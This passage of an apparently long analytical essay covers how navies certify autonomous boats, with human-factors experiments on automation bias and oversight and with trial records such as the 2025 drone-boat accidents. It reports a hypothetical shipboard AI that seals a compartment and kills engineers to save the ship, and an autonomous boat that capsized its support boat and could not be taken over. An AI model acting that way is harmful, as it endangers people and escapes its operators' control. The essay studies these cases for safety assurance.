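The controller can be a person or authorised software. The guide calls either one a "control entity", a term also used in MIL-STD-882E. It suggests placing checkpoints in an AI system's decisions, where a person or a runtime monitor can review what the system plans to do. A monitor doesn't get tired, and engineers can test it thousands of times, so its contribution is easier to demonstrate than a person's. But if it uses the same radar data as the steering software, it will miss any unlit fishing boat that the software misses, while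 a person looking at a camera might see it.

### Britain's two halves of a safety case

A British naval safety case must show that the vessel is "safe to operate" and that its crew will "operate safely". Engineers in the vessel's platform authority argue the first part, and the Royal Navy argues the second. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, compares this to the British system for cars, where the Ministry of Transport test certifies the car, the driving licence certifies the driver, and the two together make a safe road user.

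Autonomy blurs the division between certifying equipment and examining crew because software takes over part of the crew's work. If a crewed boat turns the wrong way in front of a ferry, investigators can look for a fault in the rudder or a mistake by the helmsman. On an autonomous boat, the cause can be a fault in the steering software, which is both an equipment fault and an error of seamanship. The engineers who certify rudders may know little about judging traffic, and the officers who examine helmsmen may know little about software.

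The Defence Maritime Regulator's guide keeps both parts and sets out a process for applying them. A registration committee first decides whether a system is a vessel or equipment, based on its size, speed and payload, where it will operate, and what it looks like to other mariners. The resulting risk category may change during the system's life. High- and medium-risk vessels need certificates for their key hazards from the Naval Authority, which certifies the ministry's ships.

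Where an uncrewed vessel cannot follow a rule written for crewed ships, the Ministry of Defence requires it to meet the rule's purpose at least as well as a crewed vessel would. For example, ships have a duty to help people in distress. A small uncrewed boat may be unable to take survivors aboard, but its remote operator must alert the authorities once aware of them. In some cases, the boat should also hold its position as a communications hub for rescuers. The operator therefore needs enough awareness of the surroundings to do more than stop the boat, and the navy's sea training authority must certify that the operator is competent.

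### The autonomous Pacific 24

In early October 2023 the Naval Authority certified an autonomous version of the Pacific 24, a small, fast boat that Royal Navy ships carry. It was one of the first boats the authority had approved for remote control with nobody aboard, the third of the IMO's four degrees of autonomy. Baker and Balfour recount the process from the applicant's side in *Certifying for Operate Safely*. Balfour worked for NavyX, the navy unit that experimented with the boat, and Baker had also worked there.

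The certificate allowed the boat to operate with nobody aboard only for experiments with autonomous systems, and only in set areas. By contrast, a Type 23 frigate can carry more than 120 people at over 20 knots in the roughest seas to perform "military operations" in general. Baker and Balfour ask whether distrust leads certifiers to hold autonomous vessels to a higher standard than crewed ones.

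They have a point, but the comparison with a frigate is not entirely fair. A frigate's certificate can be broad because its officers can judge when the weather or traffic makes a permitted activity unwise. Operators of an uncrewed boat can rely less on such judgement, so its certificate has to specify more limits. The frigate's rules also draw on centuries of experience and thousands of accidents.

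Their complaint about demonstrations is more persuasive. The regulations set goals, such as safe navigation, but don't specify how to show that a boat meets them. NavyX had success criteria for its own trials, but the regulators who watched had no specific criteria for deciding whether the boat was safe. Without such criteria, an applicant cannot know how much evidence to collect, and a regulator may keep asking for more. Baker and Balfour propose minimum standards based on a vessel's size and purpose, with room for engineering judgement.

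The human supervisors also earned less credit in practice than the procedures suggested. When people were aboard during remote control, one had to be ready to press the physical emergency stop, and another had to be there in case someone fell overboard or was injured. The supposedly uncrewed boat therefore needed a crew of two, mainly to supervise it. Baker and Balfour cite research suggesting that people who only supervise lose practice and become complacent, and they doubt that such a crew could intervene as well as one that normally steers. Adding supervisors may therefore satisfy a regulator without making the boat much safer.

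Removing the crew also meant that a collision endangered only people on other vessels. Those responsible for the operating and platform halves of the safety case disagreed over who should account for that risk. The operating side had done so when people were aboard, but certifiers asked the platform engineers to do it for uncrewed boats. The engineers could provide an emergency stop that switched off the automation on command or when the link failed, and they could set an electronic boundary for the boat. But they could not keep other people out of the area or ensure that an operator pressed the stop in time.

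Baker and Balfour would keep the two halves but clarify each side's duties. The platform authority would show that the boat behaves predictably when nobody is controlling it directly, and that operators have either enough awareness of its surroundings or sufficient fail-safes. The navy would remain responsible for the risk of using it, including the risk to outsiders. This division makes sense for a remotely controlled boat because the engineers can show what the operator will see and the navy can show how well its operators respond.

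### What a Lloyd's Register certificate leaves out

Navies often use evidence from classification societies, private organisations that check ships against technical rules. The Pacific 24 needed a certificate under the unmanned marine systems code of Lloyd's Register, a British society, and another under Britain's workboat code. But Baker and Balfour report that many naval certifiers would not accept the Lloyd's Register certificate as significant evidence, because it mainly covers whether basic functions work, such as starting and stopping on command.

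The certificate did not cover the boat's stopping distance or the distance at which it could identify another object, and the time an operator has to act depends on both. It could therefore confirm that the emergency stop worked, but not that an operator would have time to use it. If the boat in the earlier example needed 240 metres to stop instead of 60, its operator would have about 25 seconds instead of 43, even though the stop button would work just as well.

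Lloyd's Register has a reasonable excuse for not setting universal minimum distances. One set of distances could not suit both a workboat and a 300-metre container ship, and the society has few accidents involving uncrewed vessels to learn from. A certificate could still record the distances measured for a particular boat. Naval certifiers could use these measurements while the society gathers enough experience to write limits for each class of vessel.

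### How far the international code reaches

Merchant shipping has the same problem, and existing rules do not fully solve it, as IMO's members acknowledged when they adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code applies only to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026).

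The ship's master remains responsible at all times, even when working ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). The rules on other remote operators are looser. The IMO committee that adopted the code agreed that national authorities "may" consider the existing international standards for seafarers' training and watchkeeping when setting requirements for remote operations centre jobs, so two countries could require very different qualifications for the same job. The British navy, by contrast, requires its remote operators to satisfy the sea training authority.

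A national authority may also treat a remote operations centre as part of the ship's bridge and machinery space. This could make it easier to apply rules written for people on board to people in the centre. The committee told its working group to finalise separate certificates for ships and operations centres, and navies could usefully do the same. A centre's certificate could cover its staffing, radio links and the number of boats it may control. A navy could then update that certificate without recertifying every boat.

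The code will probably change before it becomes binding. IMO has planned a period in which countries report their experience with it, and some of the committee's members want that work to cover the skills of masters and remote operators. Others thought the code did not cover communications networks well enough. The committee ran out of time to design the reporting scheme in May and postponed it to the December session. IMO aims to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, but several delegations called that unrealistic and suggested 2036.

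Even a mandatory code is unlikely to bind warships directly, because IMO plans to attach it to SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, which exempts warships. The code could still affect them indirectly in Britain, where the Ministry of Defence requires all defence shipping to achieve results at least as good as those in SOLAS. A new chapter on autonomous ships would therefore give naval certifiers a benchmark. It would matter most for large uncrewed ships, because for boats as small as the Pacific 24 the ministry refers to other rules, such as the workboat code, which has covered uncrewed vessels since its third edition.

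### Licensing software like a captain

Costello and Xu would license collision-avoidance software much as navies license captains and pilots, by observing how it performs and gradually giving it more freedom. For the patrol boat's software, the stages might be:

1. pass an examination on the collision regulations in a simulator;
2. steer in open water by day, with a safety observer aboard;
3. steer in harbour traffic and at night, still with an observer;
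4. operate without an observer in a named area, with a remote operator on watch.

An examiner could hold the software at any stage or send it back after a mistake. The Pacific 24's certificate already resembles a learner's licence, since it limited the boat to certain waters and one purpose. Licensing also suits goal-based rules, because an experienced captain can judge whether a turn was seamanlike without expressing "safe distance" as a number.

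The comparison has weaknesses. Examiners know roughly how people learn and what they tend to get wrong, so they can be fairly confident that a lieutenant who handles 50 encounters well will handle the 51st. Software may handle the same 50 and then fail because the next boat is painted an unusual colour. An update can also alter how the software behaves in every encounter, so the navy would have to decide which updates require a new examination.

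A captain's dangerous habit affects one ship, but a fault in licensed software may be present on every boat in the fleet. A correction would also benefit every boat, and the navy can test software far more often than it can examine an officer.

The Royal Navy examines ships and crews together through its sea training organisation. Baker and Balfour ask how it could examine a ship without a crew, and suggest running much of the examination in simulation, then adding a day or two to the sea trials. Simulation would allow hundreds or thousands of encounters, although an examiner would still need to know how many are enough. They also warn that a simulator cannot reproduce all the disorder of the real sea. A simulated examination can therefore identify software that should fail more reliably than it can confirm that the remaining software should pass.

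### Does AI need a third kind of assurance?

Spayne and colleagues doubt that either half of the British safety case can accommodate AI. Their example is a fire on a warship. An automated alarm follows fixed rules, so heat and smoke together might set off a spray system. An AI in charge of the whole ship might also consider the enemy nearby, the position of the crew and a maintenance record of a leaking fuel valve. In their scenario, it seals the compartment with the engineers inside and floods it with gas, which kills them but saves the ship.

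No table of inputs and outputs could cover every such decision, and a court might later ask for a justification. The team argues that the usual methods for certifying software cannot assess an AI whose decisions are this unpredictable. The navy's training authorities cannot assess it either, because they know how to train people but not how to check a model's training data. The team therefore proposes a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", in which data scientists would examine the AI and its training data. The existing checks on the vessel and on any people involved would continue.

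The new category would matter most at Spayne and colleagues' fourth degree of autonomy, where a system works in largely unrestricted conditions and people can override it but very rarely do. An operator at that level gets little practice and deserves little credit, so the AI's reliability matters more. The researchers would also let operators turn autonomy up or down as conditions change. Some developers they interviewed had left out manual controls and later had to add them or abandon their trials.

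One reply is that most boats now in use do not need the third category. Baker and Balfour think clearer duties within the two existing halves would be enough, but their boat was approved for remote control. Spayne and colleagues regard the IMO's degrees as mostly variations on remote control and are concerned with machines that exercise judgement. Both teams could be right about different vessels.

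Another option, which the Pentagon's precepts allow, is to put AI behind a simpler monitor that engineers can certify by established methods. This works well for collisions, because the monitor can stop the boat regardless of why the AI chose its course. It works less well when the decision requires judgement. No simple monitor can determine whether an approaching speedboat is hostile, and in the case of the fire in the sealed compartment, a monitor that blocked the gas might save the engineers but lose the ship.

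For such decisions, Spayne and colleagues make a good case that certifiers need new expertise, but their method is still a proposal. They were testing it by interviewing commanders, designers and safety officials. Those interviews can show whether these people would accept the method, but not whether it would detect an unsafe AI. Spayne and colleagues also accept that some systems may never qualify, and advise developers to consider first whether a task needs autonomy. For the ship's fire, a conventional alarm and a trained engineer might be easier to certify.

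## What experiments with operators show

A certifier who gives a remote operator credit for preventing collisions needs to know how often operators succeed. Experiments are the most direct way to find out. Researchers can put dozens of people through the same emergency, change one condition at a time, and record who notices the problem, who understands it and who acts in time. Few such experiments involve boats, so navies must also use results from studies of simulated drones, aircraft identification and a nuclear control room.

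### Taking over a ferry from ashore

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* reports a simulator experiment by Erik Veitch and four colleagues, in a setting fairly close to a naval control centre. The 32 participants were either expert navigators or video gamers. According to Veitch's dataset for the study, their task was to supervise autonomous ferries from land and take preventive action if needed.

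Each participant faced two emergencies. The automation detected the first and handed over control, but the participant had to detect the second. The researchers also varied four conditions: how long participants watched passively (5 or 30 minutes), how many vessels they supervised (one or three), how long they had to act (20 or 60 seconds), and whether they had a decision support system, which is software that helps a person choose a response.

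People did worse with three vessels, with less time and without the decision support. Navigators and gamers both had useful skills, and neither group outperformed the other. The length of the wait affected how bored people were but made little difference to their performance.

That last result may not hold for a naval watch, which lasts for hours. The longest wait in the experiment was half an hour, about as long as people could watch a quiet display in the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited. The result on the time available to take over supports Frizell and Weir's advice to avoid designs that depend on a takeover at short notice. But nobody had more than 60 seconds, so the experiment can't show how much time would be enough.

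The groups were also small. Five factors with two options each make 32 combinations, as many as there were participants. A comparison on one factor therefore has about 16 people in each group, and a comparison on two factors has about eight. In the 2023 version of the paper, gamers had an advantage that depended on the number of vessels and the decision support, and a longer wait mattered when time was short. The published version gives less emphasis to both effects. A navy should not choose its recruits on the basis of either version, but the effects of time, vessel numbers and decision support appear in both and are easier to believe.

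Researchers can also estimate takeover time by asking experienced people. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* surveyed master mariners about taking control of a ship, and examined whether their answers depended on their time at sea, the traffic, the weather and fatigue. The answers should help researchers design realistic simulator exercises, one of the uses the paper proposes. They are a poor substitute for measured takeover times, because a captain who feels ready after two minutes may still have missed a vessel.

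### Supervising several vehicles

The ferry experiment shows that three vessels are harder to supervise than one, but it does not show whether the difficulty begins at two vessels or three, or how much harder it would be to supervise six. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four simulated drones, the longest waits occurred because operators did not notice a problem. Adding vessels therefore lengthens the queue and also adds displays on which operators can miss a problem.

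Researchers in Japan are studying the noticing step more closely. Murai (2026) presented *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* at a June 2026 seminar of MEGURI 2040, a Japanese autonomous-ship programme. The study describes an experiment in which a captain monitors four vessels at once. The captain sees replayed data from real voyages, including radar, charts, camera views and sound, while an eye tracker and a heart monitor record their response.

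Replaying real voyages gives the captain realistic traffic, and the eye tracker can show how long the captain goes without looking at a particular vessel. But the captain cannot change the course of a recorded voyage, so the method can test only whether the captain notices and perhaps understands the traffic. A simulator is still needed to test whether the captain would give a command in time.

### Accepting or rejecting the machine's judgement

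An operator who notices a contact may still have to decide whether to believe the software's label for it. Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants were told that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others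 that it was still being tested.

How often people changed their answer after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, while people who know more have learned the technology's limits.

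The pattern is plausible, but it reflects willingness to change an answer, whether or not the change was a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, while guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested adviser. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since about three-quarters of the sample scored below 0.32 on a background scale that runs from 0 to 1.

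A later experiment measures error better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their figures on wrong advice come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

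| | West Point cadets | Public sample |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public sample to follow the AI into an error. They also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still under test, while the public sample switched at nearly the same rate for both.

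Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but the comparison can't separate its effect from other differences between the groups. The cadets were much better at the task, and people who can find the right answer themselves have less reason to abandon it. The researchers adjusted for scores from five practice rounds, which are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier, before ChatGPT had made AI tools familiar to many people.

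The paper also puts algorithm aversion at about 45% in both groups. This is weak evidence of distrust, because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the participant's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

Serving personnel seem more wary when the decision is whether to kill. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a close replica of an AI system used to recommend military targets. Their two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers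 than from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

This is a large study of the right kind of people, and it is a reason not to assume that soldiers will simply approve whatever a machine recommends. However, it compares trust in the AI with trust in human officers. If participants approved strikes too readily whether an officer or the AI recommended them, a lower approval rate for the AI would not show that they were checking its recommendations properly. Participants also faced no risk of killing someone by mistake and no pressure from a commander waiting for the next target. Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

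The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* reports a third possibility, that people may not always consider an AI aid's data, contrary to the usual assumption. Participants made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations, and the researchers monitored what they did instead of relying on a survey. If people ignore the aid, a human and an AI working together could perform no better than the human alone, so a safety case should not count the aid as an extra protection without testing it.

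The experiments involved different kinds of decision, so their results don't contradict one another. A quick judgement about the shape of a wing has no consequences for the participant, but approving a strike that may kill civilians is a moral burden even in a simulation. An operator supervising an armed boat makes both kinds of decision. The operator might accept the software's label for a radar echo without much thought, then hesitate over its recommendation to fire, even though the recommendation depends on the label.

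These results provide little evidence about the case of the unlit fishing boat that the software mistakes for waves. There the software gives no advice to accept or reject, so the risk is an error of omission, which the experiment with the cadets could not measure. The second emergency in the ferry experiment is closer to this case, because participants had to detect the danger themselves.

People tend to ignore good advice from unreliable automation and accept bad advice from reliable automation, as Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) note in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. A navy that tests its operators with an error-prone prototype may therefore overestimate how well they will catch the finished version's mistakes.

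### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people less able to take over from it. Psychologists later called a version of this idea the "lumberjack effect", because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. A higher degree of automation (DOA) is predicted to improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence for this prediction, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

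The meta-analysis divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher when a system does more at one stage or takes over a later one. For example, a display that marks a contact as a small boat helps with analysis, while software that orders a turn to starboard has also chosen the action.

The team ranked the versions of automation in each experiment from least to most automated, then correlated that ranking with people's performance. More automation tended to go with better performance when the automation worked (an average correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) and with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). More automation also tended to reduce workload and people's awareness of the situation.

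These figures show how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much. A certifier can't tell from a correlation of −0.34 whether operators of a highly automated boat would miss 5% more failures or 50% more. All but four of the experiments used students, and only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

The effect looked much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose the action. The correlation after a breakdown was −0.90, and the team recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions when recovery from failures matters. This advice is sensible, but the correlation is fragile because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group.

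In an older experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them. When it had chosen between options for them, they had a lower workload and better awareness of the situation. On a boat, this would be a reason to give operators regular practice at the controls. It also casts some doubt on the idea that choosing actions is always the stage to protect from automation.

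The most direct challenge came from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), in which licensed operating crews followed realistic procedures in a nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. The predicted drop in performance after a failure did not appear, and the crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

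Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested their prediction. Their main objections were:

- The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the automation that guided the crews through their procedures kept working.
- The awareness test asked which measurements were important, and not what their current values were.
- The crews' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.
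- With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a drop in performance.

The first objection is the strongest. The stuck valve in the nuclear experiment is like an engine failure on a boat whose navigation software still works. Good software would quite plausibly help an operator deal with a broken engine. A fault in the software itself is more worrying, and the experiment did not include one.

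The objection about awareness is also reasonable, but *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance.

The nuclear study, however, used qualified crews on a realistic task, which few of the 18 laboratory experiments did. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted whether experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, and preferred to derive design principles from what happens in real settings. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work. The safest course for a navy is to assume that the effect may occur on its boats and to test for it by making the software, as well as the engine, fail during trials.

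It is also uncertain whether the older findings apply to generative AI, such as a chatbot that advises an operator. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that the classic experiments involved trained operators with narrowly defined tasks, while nearly a billion people now use generative AI for almost anything. "Trained" must be read loosely here, because some participants were students who had only briefly practised an experimental task. A naval operator would be properly trained but could ask a chatbot about anything from a radar echo to a legal rule, and the older experiments did not cover that combination.

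### What operators say about trust

Experiments can show that people rely on automation too much or too little, but interviews are often better for finding out why. Lynch's doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (2025), used interviews and other methods to study how operators of uncrewed ships make decisions. These operators lack the physical cues they would have on board, so they depend more on their displays. For instance, an officer on a bridge can feel the engine's vibration change, but an operator ashore learns of it only if a sensor reports it.

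Lynch investigated seven factors drawn from a review of earlier research: decision support, trust, transparency, teamwork, the division of roles, accountability and situation awareness. Lynch then used interviews to develop design and training principles in four areas: forming realistic expectations of the automation, supporting the operator as a supervisor, helping people process digital information, and handling faults and recovering the vessel. The analysis of trust covered what displays indicate, the condition of the technology and operators' past experience. This suggests that new operators need to see the automation both succeed and fail, since a manual cannot provide that experience.

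Lynch also predicted errors in a remote control centre by breaking an environmental survey into small steps and asking what could go wrong at each. Designers can use this method before the system or its users exist. It can show, for example, that operators might confuse two similar buttons, but not how often they would. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues likewise used interviews to work out what drone pilots need to intervene in automated flight.

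In another part of the thesis, Lynch developed a checklist that may be useful to certifiers. It lists human and machine behaviours for observers to look for in a team, such as confirming messages, monitoring each other's performance and providing backup. Baker and Balfour asked how a navy could examine a ship without a crew, and an examiner could use such a list to judge the operator and the software together. The navy would first have to show that teams with high scores handle emergencies better.

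### Remedies that helped and remedies that did not

Decision support improved performance in the ferry experiment, but Cummings and Mitchell's scheduling aid distracted some drone users, who became absorbed in it. The difference may be that an aid saves work when it proposes a response to an immediate danger, but adds work when it lets users keep refining a plan.

When explanations gave the Israeli personnel more detailed information, they trusted the AI as much as human officers, and the researchers report that they evaluated its recommendations more thoughtfully. However, greater acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They report that the most effective designs make people check the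 machine's output. On a boat, the software could have the operator mark a contact on the camera picture before it shows its own label.

Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied drone supervision in *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability*. They concluded that operators need specific information about how uncertain the automation is, and that even this might not be enough. An operator who learns that the software is 80% sure of a label still has to decide how to handle the 20% chance that the label is wrong.

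*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested a combination of two aids in simulated air traffic control. One highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and the other was more advanced. The results suggest that the highlighting can help people catch the advanced aid's failures as long as the highlighting is reliable. When both aids failed, people detected fewer failures, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to decide where to look.

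Boats are vulnerable to this combination. If the markers on the operator's screen and the steering software rely on the same radar data, a contact that the software misses will have no marker either. The operator then has less reason to look at that part of the sea than if the screen had no markers.

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the person and the machine as conditions change. Johnson (2025) discusses it as a way to reduce the trade-off between better routine performance and poorer recovery from failures. It might suit a control centre where one operator has a quiet hour followed by three calls at once. But an operator who doesn't notice a transfer of control may wait for the software to do a task that is now the operator's.

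Training operators on failures ought to help, and it would cost less than redesigning a boat. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis exposed participants to automation failures during training, so their results may exaggerate the problem for a navy that does. The West Point cadets' better performance is consistent with a benefit from training, but a proper test would randomly assign recruits from the same intake to train with or without software failures.

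### Rare failures and long watches

Most of these experiments are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting success rates. If people do worse with three vessels than with one in a simulator, the same is probably true at sea, because the artificial setting affects both groups. The percentage who succeed is much harder to apply to work at sea. The ferry participants faced two emergencies in one session and had good reason to expect something to happen. At sea, by contrast, if a boat's software misjudges one encounter in 1,000 and its operator sees 20 encounters a watch, the operator will face an error about once in 50 watches.

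That difference probably makes laboratory results too optimistic, but other differences make them too pessimistic. Students and gamers learn unfamiliar equipment in a short session, while a naval operator would know the boat, the harbour and the controls. Fear can sharpen attention or disrupt it, and an experiment in which nobody is in danger can't show which would happen. A navy therefore can't correct a laboratory figure by subtracting a fixed percentage.

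Small samples also limit what these experiments can show. If all 32 participants in an experiment stopped the boat in time, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that operators fail less often than about once in 11 attempts. Supporting a success rate of at least 95% at the same confidence level would take 59 successes in a row, and that rate would apply only to the conditions in the simulator.

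A navy could collect more relevant data by adding simulated contacts to operators' screens during ordinary watches, without telling them when. Thirty operators, each shown two such contacts over a few months, would provide 60 results, including some from the end of a night watch. Two results from the same person are not fully independent, so the navy would need somewhat more than 59 to make the same claim. It would also have to run the tests in open water, where stopping a real boat for a simulated contact would do no harm.

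## What trials at sea and in the air have shown

A sea trial combines the real boat, radio link, operator and weather, which no simulator fully does. Trials should therefore be the best source for how often people have to intervene and how often they succeed, both of which a safety case needs. Navies and manufacturers rarely publish either figure. They usually announce how far a vessel travelled and how much of that distance the software steered, so outsiders have to work out from other details who intervened and why.

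### Sea Hunter's engine trouble

In 2018 Sea Hunter, a 40-metre prototype that the defence contractor Leidos built for the US military, sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back. The U.S. Navy called it the first ship to do so autonomously. According to *‘A.I., Captain’* (Pressman, 2019), the Navy had wanted a crossing with "no human hands on", but engineers had to board the ship on the way to Hawaii. About 1,500 nautical miles from San Diego, in swells of nearly 3 metres, one of its two engines shut down. Engineers from an escort ship carrying 14 support staff crossed in an inflatable boat, traced the fault to a software setting and had Sea Hunter running properly again in under an hour. The ten-day return voyage passed without incident.

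That intervention had a known cause and a good result. There may have been others, because a Leidos statement in Seapower Magazine in January 2019 mentions "very short-duration boardings" to check electrical and propulsion systems. Pressman reports that the navigation software worked as advertised, but doesn't say how many boardings there were or how many commands, if any, people sent to the ship.

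The repair depended on the escort, because a ship leaving San Diego at 20 knots would have taken just over three days to reach the same spot. It also depended on handrails and a non-slip deck coating, which Leidos added after its first test trips. The original design had neither, partly because the Navy wanted a ship that could resist boarders, so designing a vessel to prevent capture may also make it harder to repair.

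Sea Hunter might have reached Hawaii on its other engine, but nobody tested that. The voyage is good evidence that the software could hold a course across an ocean, but much weaker evidence that the ship could have made the crossing without people nearby.

### What "97% autonomous" leaves out

The Pentagon's Ghost Fleet Overlord programme converted commercial vessels into uncrewed ones and sent two of them from the Gulf Coast to California. The first, Ranger, covered more than 4,700 nautical miles in 2020, about 97% of it autonomously (Lopez, *DOD's Autonomous Vessel Sails Through Transit Test, Participates in Exercise Dawn Blitz*, 2021). The second, Nomad, covered 4,421 nautical miles, 98% of it autonomously (U.S. Navy, *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit*, 2021). Both went through the Panama Canal in manual mode.

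The canal is about 44 nautical miles long, but people steered farther than that on both voyages. Manual steering made up 3% of Ranger's voyage, or about 140 nautical miles, so nearly 100 of those miles were outside the canal. The equivalent figure for Nomad is about 45 miles. These are rough estimates because the published percentages are rounded, and some of the manual steering was probably routine work near a port. Lopez says Ranger's crew guided it only a "few times". Neither Lopez nor the Navy gives the number of takeovers or the reasons for them.

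The percentage of time a vessel operates autonomously doesn't show how often people took over. In a naval exercise after its transit, Ranger operated autonomously for more than 130 hours, about 98% of its time under way. The other 2%, a little over two and a half hours, could have been a single takeover on the way into harbour or 160 one-minute takeovers, one for every 50 minutes at sea. A certifier would treat those two records very differently.

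Ranger also had a crew on board, while sailors ashore handled the mission. If the software had turned the wrong way, the crew could have corrected it without a radio link. The transit therefore provides almost no evidence about whether an operator ashore would have noticed the mistake in time.

The transits were a better test of machinery. The head of the Navy reported few reliability issues on Ranger's voyage, according to Marine Industry News' *Ghost Fleet ship transits Panama Canal*. Members of Congress worried more about engines and generators than about steering, and Sea Hunter's engine trouble suggests they had reason to. Seapower Magazine's *Rigorous Systems Engineering Vital for Ensuring USV Reliability, Admiral Says* reports that Rear Admiral Casey Moton, who then ran the Navy's uncrewed vessel programmes, promised to test such equipment on land as well as at sea.

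The U.S. Navy has also tested control over long distances. In June 2025 its engineers launched a USV called Lightfish from South Carolina to cross the Atlantic and tracked it from shore. The Navy said the aim was to prove command and control across an ocean and between military regions.

### The boats that went wrong in 2025

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes what happened on 23 June 2025 as support boats were towing several small drone boats out of a Californian harbour for a test. The drones were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), which BlackSea Technologies builds for the US Navy. Some carried autonomy software from the defence contractor L3Harris and others from Anduril.

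The GARCs had their engines in neutral, and the plan was to leave autonomy off until they were well out to sea. An operator on the dock then accidentally sent a command that removed the safety lock from one of the L3Harris boats, and it switched into autonomous mode. In that mode it had to stay 80 metres from every other object, including the support boat it was tied to, which was impossible unless the tow line was longer than that. The autonomous boat lurched forward, swerved from side to side and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. It then turned back and sped towards the capsized boat.

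The towing captain could not take control of the drone. A second captain drove a support boat between the drone and the towing captain, who was in the water, and a third boat made the rescue. The incident lasted three minutes. In terms of the five steps, the first person to notice the problem could not transmit a command, so the others had to put another vessel at risk.

Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to the drones to block accidental commands and made the boats show clearly which mode they were in. Both changes are sensible, but neither would let the captain of a towing vessel stop a boat that had started moving for some other reason.

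Accounts of the cause differ but are compatible. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the boat had received an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on". L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had combined to cause this accident and a later one, and that the problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the added autonomy software. Someone did send a command by mistake, but a single message from the dock should not have been enough to free a boat under tow.

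The second accident happened in July, during another Navy test off California. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat as probably a Corsair, made by BlackSea's competitor Saronic, and the other as probably a GARC, which seemed to continue on its course.

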